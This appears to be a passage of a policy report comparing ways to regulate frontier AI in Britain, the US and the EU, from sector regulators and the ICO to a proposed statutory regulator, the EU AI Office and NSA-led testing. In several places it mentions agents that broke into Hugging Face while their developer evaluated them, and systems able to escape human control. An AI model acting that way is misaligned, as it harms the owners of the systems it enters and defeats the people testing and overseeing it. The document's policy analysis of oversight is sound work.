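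Existing regulators vary widely in their capacity to deal with AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the committee in February that it had about 100 technology experts, around 60 of them in AI and machine learning. A few years ago that would have been a respectable size for a national AI institute. The EHRC, by contrast, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut over ten years, with only a small increase due. Funding rules explain part of the difference, because Ofcom can charge fees to the industries it regulates while the EHRC depends on a government grant. Even a regulator with money may struggle to hire at public sector pay. Giving all regulators the same principles did not reduce these differences.

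In January 2026 ministers tried again, writing to 19 regulators, in fields from aviation to school inspection, to ask each for a published AI plan and a yearly progress report (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). They did not write to Ofcom or the EHRC. In the template for the letters, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked for the plans by May. They suggested guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that suit regularly updated products, and "sandboxes" where firms can try out a product under supervision.

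The letter was mainly about growth. Kendall and Kyle asked each regulator to report yearly, with metrics, on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, and to identify regulatory barriers to remove. They did not ask for a count of harms and offered no money. A regulator could have answered them in full without saying whether it employed anyone able to test an AI system.

The regulators replied. The Bank of England's deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026), wrote on 1 April that safe AI innovation had been a focus for several years, and the ICO (2026) published its response on 29 May, covering its work on automated decisions and biometrics. The Health Research Authority had published its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) a day earlier. The plan's second sentence, on how regulation should support investment and productivity, repeats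 the ministers' wording exactly. Regulators respond to ministers' requests, so it matters a good deal that ministers asked for growth.

### What Parliament found

This approach should work best in finance, where regulators have strong powers, long experience and secure income. The two main regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that existing rules gave enough protection, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In its January 2026 report, the committee disagreed and accused regulators of "exposing the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm". Law360's *Lax AI Policy In UK Finance Sector Risks Harm, MPs Warn* (2026) adds that the committee gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to publish practical guidance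 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on who within a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. These are basic questions, but nearly three years after the white paper the well-resourced FCA had not answered them to the committee's satisfaction, and it is not obvious that more money would have helped.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a broader criticism. Its September report called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. That claim about powers is too broad for medical devices, but it fits the three regulators who gave evidence in February. None of them can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, although organisations must consult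 the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data.

The regulators were less worried about their powers. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports, and Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom did identify a gap: some AI chatbots and image generators are not clearly covered by the online safety rules. Regulators have reasons to call their own powers sufficient, because the alternative may be a rival body, but they also know better than the committee what they can already do.

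Ministers have not yet said which view they accept. The deadline for replying to the human rights report passed with no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry and wants an AI law. In November 2026 a second committee, which covers business and science, called for a separate statutory regulator for AI. At the start of December the 2023 approach was still in force, but it had few defenders in Parliament's committees.

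### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Regulators that share a problem need a way to agree on a consistent answer. The ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) for this in July 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. In March 2023 the UK government (2023) wrote that the forum was well placed to help regulators apply the new AI principles, and asked whether it could also support regulators outside its membership. Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF* that the forum coordinates its members but has no power to break a deadlock. If two members disagree about an AI product, they have to settle it between themselves.

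The DRCF's recent work on personal AI agents shows the strengths of this approach. These agents shop, pay and deal with businesses for their users, so a single purchase can raise questions about payments, personal data and misleading recommendations at once. On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers, setting out what it expects of firms that sell agents. When a new AI assistant went on sale in Britain around the start of December, several regulators responded the same week, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They told businesses that consumer law applies to AI products and that firms remain responsible for what their agents do.

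A new agency that still had to find offices and a chief executive would be unlikely to do this as quickly. So far, though, the existing regulators have mostly published expectations, which will matter only if somebody enforces them against the first firm that ignores them.

The forum is also small, still with four members more than three years after the government raised the idea of a wider role. The MHRA does not belong, so the ICO is the only member with an interest in the X-ray program. The EHRC doesn't belong either, although it worked with the members on a single project on fairness in AI.

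### A regulator that reached the developers

The ICO has gone furthest in applying existing powers to AI models. Data protection law covers the processing of personal data in any sector, and developers train their models on large amounts of it, so the ICO can deal with them directly without waiting for a bank or hospital to use the model. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had made or promised changes after a programme of supervision. The changes involved clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

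The ICO already had powers over AI companies without a new AI law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, it is also gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses, which AISI cannot do. The ICO has made enquiries with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and uses of AI agents, so Britain already has an outside check on its own testers.

Still, the achievement has limits. Some of the changes are only promises, which the ICO says it is monitoring. xAI is not among the ten developers, and the ICO is investigating it instead, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit*. The ICO also admits that the way developers train models makes parts of data protection law technically hard to comply with, and it has raised this with the government. For instance, people have a right to have their data deleted, but developers cannot simply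 delete one person's data from a trained model. Most importantly, the ICO's remit is personal data, so a model that gave accurate instructions for growing anthrax might still comply with data protection law.

### Who looks after the general-purpose model

Critics of this approach mainly object that no regulator is responsible for what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has put it to use. Supporters reply that regulators could share a technical unit that tests each important model once and gives them all the results, so the MHRA, the FCA and Ofcom would not each need a laboratory. Montgomery wanted something similar in Washington, a "Center of Competence" that would advise agencies without regulating anyone itself. The regulators who gave evidence in February also preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator.

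Britain has already tried part of this. In 2020 the standards committee doubted that regulators could cope with AI without guidance from a central body. It wanted the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to provide that guidance, with its independence protected by statute. The centre never got that statute, and in 2024 the science department renamed it and kept it as an internal unit. By then, a House of Lords inquiry into large language models was asking the government to resource its central support teams faster, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. A shared unit is a sensible idea, but no single regulator has much reason to fund one every year, so it needs an owner who will.

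AISI is now the obvious candidate to serve regulators because it has the staff and the methods. It would have to look beyond weapons and cyber-attacks to questions regulators need answered, such as whether a model update makes medical answers worse. It would also still depend on developers for access unless Parliament gave AISI or the regulators a right to demand it.

Financial law suggests how regulators might get such a right. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if the financial system depends on it, and the Bank of England and the two financial regulators then oversee the services it provides to that system. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports five more designations in November 2026. If banks came to depend on one company's AI model, designation could bring the developer under supervision without a new agency. Parliament could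 create similar powers for health or energy. But each power would cover only the services that matter to its sector, and the government expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small.

The reply works for any harm that passes through a regulated business, which is probably most of the harm that AI does today. A shared unit could test the model behind the X-ray program, and the MHRA could then make the manufacturer fix or withdraw the program. The reply works much less well for dangers that arise before a model has customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while their developer was evaluating them, when they had no customer and were not working in any sector. The ICO could ask about the personal data involved, but data protection law doesn't cover whether the developer should have been running such a test at all.

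## The case for a new regulator with legal powers

No regulator in Britain has the job of deciding whether a developer should run an experiment like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Supporters of a new regulator want to fill that gap with a single body responsible for the most capable models. It would have its own statute and could give companies orders, whereas AISI can only make requests.

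### What a statute would add

Voluntary access was already failing before the White House asked companies to withhold models from AISI in autumn 2026. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to access some of those models in time. The committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused. A government can do little more when the promise is voluntary, but a regulator with a right of access could fine a developer that refused.

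A statute could also give a regulator the power to stop a model's development or release. Developers told MPs in October 2026 that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, the Associated Press reported. Six weeks may be enough, but nobody outside Anthropic can require a longer delay if it isn't, or make competitors wait too. A common rule would help cautious companies, because a delay puts them at less of a disadvantage when their competitors face the same one.

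Supporters also expect a statute to protect the regulator from ministers, but the protection would be only partial. A statute makes interference slower and more public, and it lets the people affected go to court. No law prevented the White House from removing the head of CAISI after four days. But a determined government can still interfere with a regulator that has a statute. Ministers replaced the chair of Britain's competition authority, which has one, in January 2025 because they wanted more emphasis on growth. In March of that year President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for specific causes.

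### What became of the American proposals

Support for a US federal AI agency peaked in 2023. In May Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. Senator Michael Bennet sponsored a bill to create a commission to oversee digital platforms, including AI. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license advanced general-purpose models.

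Congress created none of these bodies, and the bills lapsed when its term ended in January 2025. Their supporters had already begun to consider less ambitious alternatives. In April 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney treated a new agency as one of four options, along with the commerce department, the energy department and a coordinating committee. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another bill in September 2025, which assigned compulsory testing of advanced models to the energy department.

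In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. It writes rules and fines its members, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could pay market salaries and avoid some of the delays of federal hiring, but the firms would be funding their own supervisor. FINRA works largely because brokers can't leave it and a public agency with legal powers checks what it does, so an AI version without such an agency would just be a trade association that writes rules for its members.

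By September, Trump was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed banning the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and halting AI development more generally until the US has safety regulations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). These positions are so far apart that a new federal agency is unlikely in the near future.

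### Guardrails for growth

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the House of Commons committee that Liam Byrne chairs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that Britain will not get the economic benefits of AI unless people trust it. Using OECD estimates, the committee calculates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It then lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, which in plainer words are these:

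1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, or how much risk is too much.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims don't need independent verification.
4. Controls on training, on containment and on a developer's own use of an unreleased model are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They don't have to report incidents or near misses.
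7. No public body can restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. It is unclear who is liable for harm and how victims get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator to enforce it. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* says the regulator could require independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer can't control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new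 assessment. This reassessment would help the maker of the X-ray program, provided the law designated the underlying model as high-risk.

The power over training and testing is the most ambitious of these. It directly addresses the Hugging Face case, in which a regulator that only approved releases would have acted too late. But a British regulator would have the least reach here, because, as the committee itself says, American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models outside British jurisdiction. The regulator could plausibly inspect Google DeepMind's work at its London headquarters, but it could not inspect a data centre in Texas. It could ban a foreign company from selling a model in Britain, which is a real threat to a company that wants British customers, but a ban would not prevent an accident during training abroad.

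The committee opened its long-term inquiry on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed the report only four weeks later, drawing partly on evidence from an earlier inquiry into AI and work. The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up. Their testimony is useful evidence of how companies behave and supports the recommendations on whistleblowers and incident reports, but it is much less useful for judging how a new regulator would perform.

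### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

Giving AISI legal powers would be quicker than creating a new regulator, because AISI already has the testers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed this, calling AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. The government would also avoid paying for two sets of specialists.

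The Commons committee disagrees, mainly on grounds of accountability. It thinks ministers should decide what risks society accepts, because they answer to Parliament. AISI should supply the technical evidence, and the regulator should enforce whatever ministers decide. Companies and the public would then know who had set a limit, on what evidence, how to challenge it, and who would act if somebody broke it. If AISI did all three jobs, a company that disputed a decision would be challenging the same people who had run the test.

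The committee also wants the government to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers and its access to talent. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) says AISI is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator might let AISI carry on roughly as before.

How well that works depends on whether AISI has to share its results with the regulator. If AISI must report a serious flaw it finds during a voluntary test, the company will treat AISI's testers as the regulator's inspectors, even if the two bodies are formally separate. If AISI can keep the result private, the regulator's own staff may have to find the same flaw again, or may never find it. The best compromise is probably to give developers a short period to fix ordinary flaws privately and to require AISI to report the most dangerous ones at once. Parliament would have to write that into law,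 since AISI and the developers can't be expected to agree on it case by case.

### One regulator for everything

In its September report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a broader body, a single, independent AI body with a statutory basis that covers every sector. The body would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, punish wrongdoing and be the central place to raise concerns about AI. It could also test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

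*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the law that the body would enforce. Shopping tools and other low-risk systems would face light duties, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee would ban some practices, including the use of software to infer people's emotions, and would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control. Somebody would have to judge whether a model belonged in that class before its developer had finished building it. That is a harder scientific question than any that AISI answers now, and a legal definition would not make it easier.

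Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object, like the R Street Institute, that one agency can't know every sector, and add that it might impose the same rules on hospitals and law firms. The Commons committee's regulator largely avoids this by concentrating on frontier developers and designated high-risk systems. But it would do little for someone whose benefits stopped because of a faulty algorithm, the sort of case the human rights committee had in mind.

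The two reports' agreement on a new statutory body carries some weight because they came from committees with different concerns. It carries slightly less because Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, also sponsors a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, so his general position was already fairly clear. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to make much progress without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

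### The government's answer so far

Ministers used to agree with much of this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it told another Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and that a consultation would follow shortly. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). That would have secured AISI's existence while leaving its relations with developers voluntary. By the end of November 2026, AISI still had no statutory footing.

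The human rights committee is still waiting for commitments. Governments normally answer select committees within two months, so a reply to the Commons report should come by mid-January 2027. Some hints of its contents are already public. Mondaq reports that the government has rejected a "kill switch", meaning a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, which is close to the power to suspend a service in the Commons report. On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage their risks, and 10 Downing Street said that he had asked companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with evaluation. Companies can still refuse all three. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so a law could still follow once there are standards to enforce.

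### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the nearest thing to a working regulator of frontier models. The European Commission created it in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act, which became law that summer, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the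 large developers have signed a code of practice that shows how to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter give the Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of release. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Office can go further if the paperwork doesn't satisfy it:

- It can demand documents and information.
- If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
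- It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

These are most of the powers that the Commons committee wants, with the important exception of control over what happens before release. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval for a new general-purpose model, and its duties mainly concern models on the European market. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a developer is still testing or uses only internally, so its coverage of an incident like the one at Hugging Face would be disputed.

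The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether they work. Its use of similar powers over online platforms suggests the likely pace. It opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and issued its first fine in that case two years later. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. Much of the Office's influence will therefore have to come from companies making changes early to avoid a case, as AI developers in Britain did when dealing with the ICO.

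The dispute over the Office's independence comes from its position within the Commission. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so it is not a separate legal body. It belongs to the directorate for digital policy, which also pays for supercomputers for European AI companies and wants more businesses to use AI. The Office itself does innovation work alongside its safety and compliance teams. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it has no matching clause for the AI Office.

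Critics worry that the Commission might avoid a strict decision if it would hurt a European company the Commission is trying to build up. The Commission also faces outside pressure because it negotiates trade with the United States, and Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A fine on an American AI developer would need the approval of commissioners who were concerned about car exports.

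Defenders answer that the Commission has combined industrial policy with competition enforcement for decades and has still fined some of the world's largest companies. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder for the Office to ignore the model quietly. The comparison with competition law is fair, but competition officials can cite decades of court judgments when a government complains. The AI Office has almost none, and it has had to recruit its specialists while taking on the work. Its first contested decision about a favoured European company would be better evidence than either side's current arguments.

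### Cost, delay and overlap

The Office shows that a government can create strong powers over frontier models without building a separate agency. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) addresses that choice by comparing three places for a new AI authority in the US government. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

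| Where the authority sits | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| New standalone agency | Keeps expertise and institutional memory in one place; no older duties to crowd out the new one | Highest set-up cost and longest delay; may duplicate sector regulators or draw work away from them |
| New office in an existing department or agency | Cheaper and quicker; can use the host's legal powers | Host may bend the office to its own priorities; other agencies may not see it as neutral |
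| New office close to the president | Neutral ground for coordinating departments | Cannot regulate directly or bind independent agencies |

A standalone agency costs more because it can't share a host organisation's personnel department, computers or lawyers. The EU avoided that cost but accepted the drawback in the second row, which its critics complain about.

The memo also compares four ways to staff the technical work. Permanent staff cost the most but have the fewest conflicts of interest. Fellows on loan from companies and universities are cheaper and more up to date, but could take a competitor's secrets back to their employer. Outside contractors may not have enough hours for difficult reviews. The fourth model is a small permanent staff that commissions analysis from a government-funded research centre. The Commons committee's plan is very similar, with AISI as the research centre.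 It would keep the regulator small, provided AISI had enough staff to do this analysis as well as its own work.

The two British proposals differ most in how exposed they are to the objection that a new regulator would overlap with existing ones. The memo describes a hypothetical authority that would identify high-consequence uses of AI across government and pass each case to the right sector regulator. It warns that the sector regulator could rubber-stamp the authority's work, or that both could end up doing the whole job. The human rights committee's regulator could easily have this problem with the MHRA or the ICO. A frontier regulator would have it less often but would still need clear boundaries with the ICO over personal data and with the bodies responsible for cyber security. New regulators in other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, had to settle similar boundaries.

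The objection that a new regulator would take too long is harder to answer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. The first draft had no specific rules for those models, so legislators had to add them while the technology was changing. Britain could move faster with a short law about a few companies. But its government has been promising one since July 2024, and most of the delay so far has come from ministers deciding whether to legislate, before anyone has had to set up a regulator.

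The R Street Institute's worry that large AI companies could use regulation against smaller rivals applies here too. OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety requirements, and TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can afford independent testing more easily. OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the biggest developers, which would spare most small firms. But a company would face its heaviest compliance bill just as it became large enough to compete with OpenAI. A regulator could reduce the problem by basing fees on revenue and accepting one good set of test results in place of several.

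## The case for security agencies or the centre of government

A new statutory regulator is some way off in Britain and further off in the United States. In the meantime, the American government has given the leading role in evaluating frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. This choice reflects the view that the worst AI risks are matters of national security, and that the people who assess them should work in a security agency or close to the head of government.

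### Why secrets and seniority might matter

If a model gives a tester a recipe for a nerve agent, a civilian team can record that the model answered and how hard it was to get round the safeguards. But judging how much the answer matters requires knowing whether the recipe would work and where real weapons programmes have got stuck, and much of that knowledge is classified. Similarly, in hacking, a tester who knows which software flaws foreign governments already exploit can better judge whether a model has found something new.

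Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

The argument is convincing about judging evaluation results but much less so about producing them. AISI relies mainly on skilled people and computing time to break through safeguards, so a civilian unit with some cleared staff and good contacts in the agencies could do much of the work. The US already has a similar arrangement, in which the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

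The other argument is seniority, which helps officials convene industry leaders quickly. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. A laboratory director at NIST would probably have waited much longer for such a meeting.

### A security agency is not a central office

People often treat these two homes as one option because both are powerful and close to secrets, but they have nearly opposite weaknesses.

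A security agency is large, and its staff and facilities will still be there after the next election. The NSA already has secure buildings and, according to Horizon, one of the strongest groups of cyber specialists in the government. But a security agency normally works in secret, and it has its own interest in the test results because it could use a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The NSA had reportedly kept a Windows flaw to itself for years before its method of exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017. Attackers then used that method in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A security agency that tests AI models will face the same choice between getting a weakness fixed and keeping it secret for its own use.

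A central office can bring departments together and get a decision from the president or prime minister. It usually has few staff and little legal power, so it depends on other organisations to do the work and on its leader to stay interested. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the American policy, had only a few dozen staff in June 2026 and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. AISI, now attached to the office around the British prime minister, is unusual in being a large technical team at the centre of government.

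### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer systems. It also directs the Treasury to form a "clearinghouse" where government and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers new AI models and sets tasks for officials to complete within 60 days.

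| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST |
| Make the final determination | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, others in the Department of War |
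| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |

The second row leaves out an ambiguity in the order. The order mentions determining the threshold and then says that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, which literally means that he sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take it to mean that he decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes he does both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch a mistake. He probably does both in practice, since the order gives nobody else the final decision on either question.

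The order gives NIST a very small role. The agencies building the benchmark only have to consult it, through the commerce secretary, although some press reports listed NIST as one of those agencies. The order does not mention CAISI.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", the first outside organisations to use it. The government also helps to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one.

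An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch. He also said the framework was meant for models with a real jump in cyber capability, not for every new version. That is attractive to developers, but a review designed never to delay a launch will have trouble dealing with a flaw that takes two months to fix. Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them.

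The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without violating the order. It may still hesitate to refuse, because the government can use other powers against it, as it did when it put export controls on Anthropic's models within weeks of the signing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that members of Congress consider how such action might affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

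Supporters of a central placement expect attention to bring funding, but the order relied on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the 2027 financial year.

### What followed

On 3 August the White House said officials had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House declined to publish it or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

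Two months is fast compared with the five years the EU needed for its powers over general-purpose models. This speed was possible because the order created no legal duties and the negotiations involved only a few companies. But an outsider can't tell whether the test that officials produced in that time is demanding.

The next step was a new body at the centre. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its four leaders:

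- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

The Super Intelligence Force combines the two variants, since an intelligence chief runs a White House body. Intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*, citing a Washington Post report. Ferguson is the only one of the four whose agency can take a company to court.

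The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses within existing law. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials expect the Force to leave managing risk mainly to the industry. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may well be right, but someone who believes that will find it hard to recommend a delay when a test goes badly.

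The Force's most visible work so far concerns the White House accord of 29 September. Under it, six companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December to agree dates. The White House said the companies would set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

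A central office is good at getting six rival companies to accept the same dates, which a small unit in a ministry would have struggled to do. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and they face no legal penalty if they miss a date.

### A compulsory version

Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, want to make the NSA's reviews mandatory. They introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, having announced it in September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying at the time that the aim was not to stop AI but to "win the race the right way".

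The Commerce Department would write the rules, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. A developer would then have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The same would apply after a substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it once by another 30.

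In general, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from a backlog, but an overworked NSA would clear models by missing deadlines. The bill's safety value would therefore depend heavily on how many reviewers the NSA had.

The bill would turn an intelligence agency into something close to a licensing authority, which the executive order specifically avoided. A developer that disagreed with a recommendation might have to challenge a classified test. Courts can handle secret evidence, but slowly, and the developer's lawyers might need clearances before they could learn what the NSA had found. MeriTalk reports that the bill went to two House committees. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors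 will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Who gets to see the results

Secrecy is the most common complaint about giving this work to the NSA. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and smaller companies can't find out what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Some of a developer's engineers, who would have to fix the problem, may not learn the details if they lack clearance.

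Hickok accepts that there is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A published test would show adversaries which kinds of attack the government can and cannot detect, and developers might train their models to do well on its questions. These risks justify hiding the questions, but not every result. The government could announce that a model had crossed the threshold and describe the precautions it needed without revealing how to repeat the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and regularly publishes advice for ordinary businesses.

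Secrecy mainly harms people who have to act on a finding. A medical regulator that wanted a manufacturer to replace the model in its X-ray program would need evidence it could show the manufacturer. A hospital choosing between two products cannot ask the NSA which is safer. CAISI could have supplied some of this information, but in the same month as the order, the administration had stopped it from publishing its assessments.

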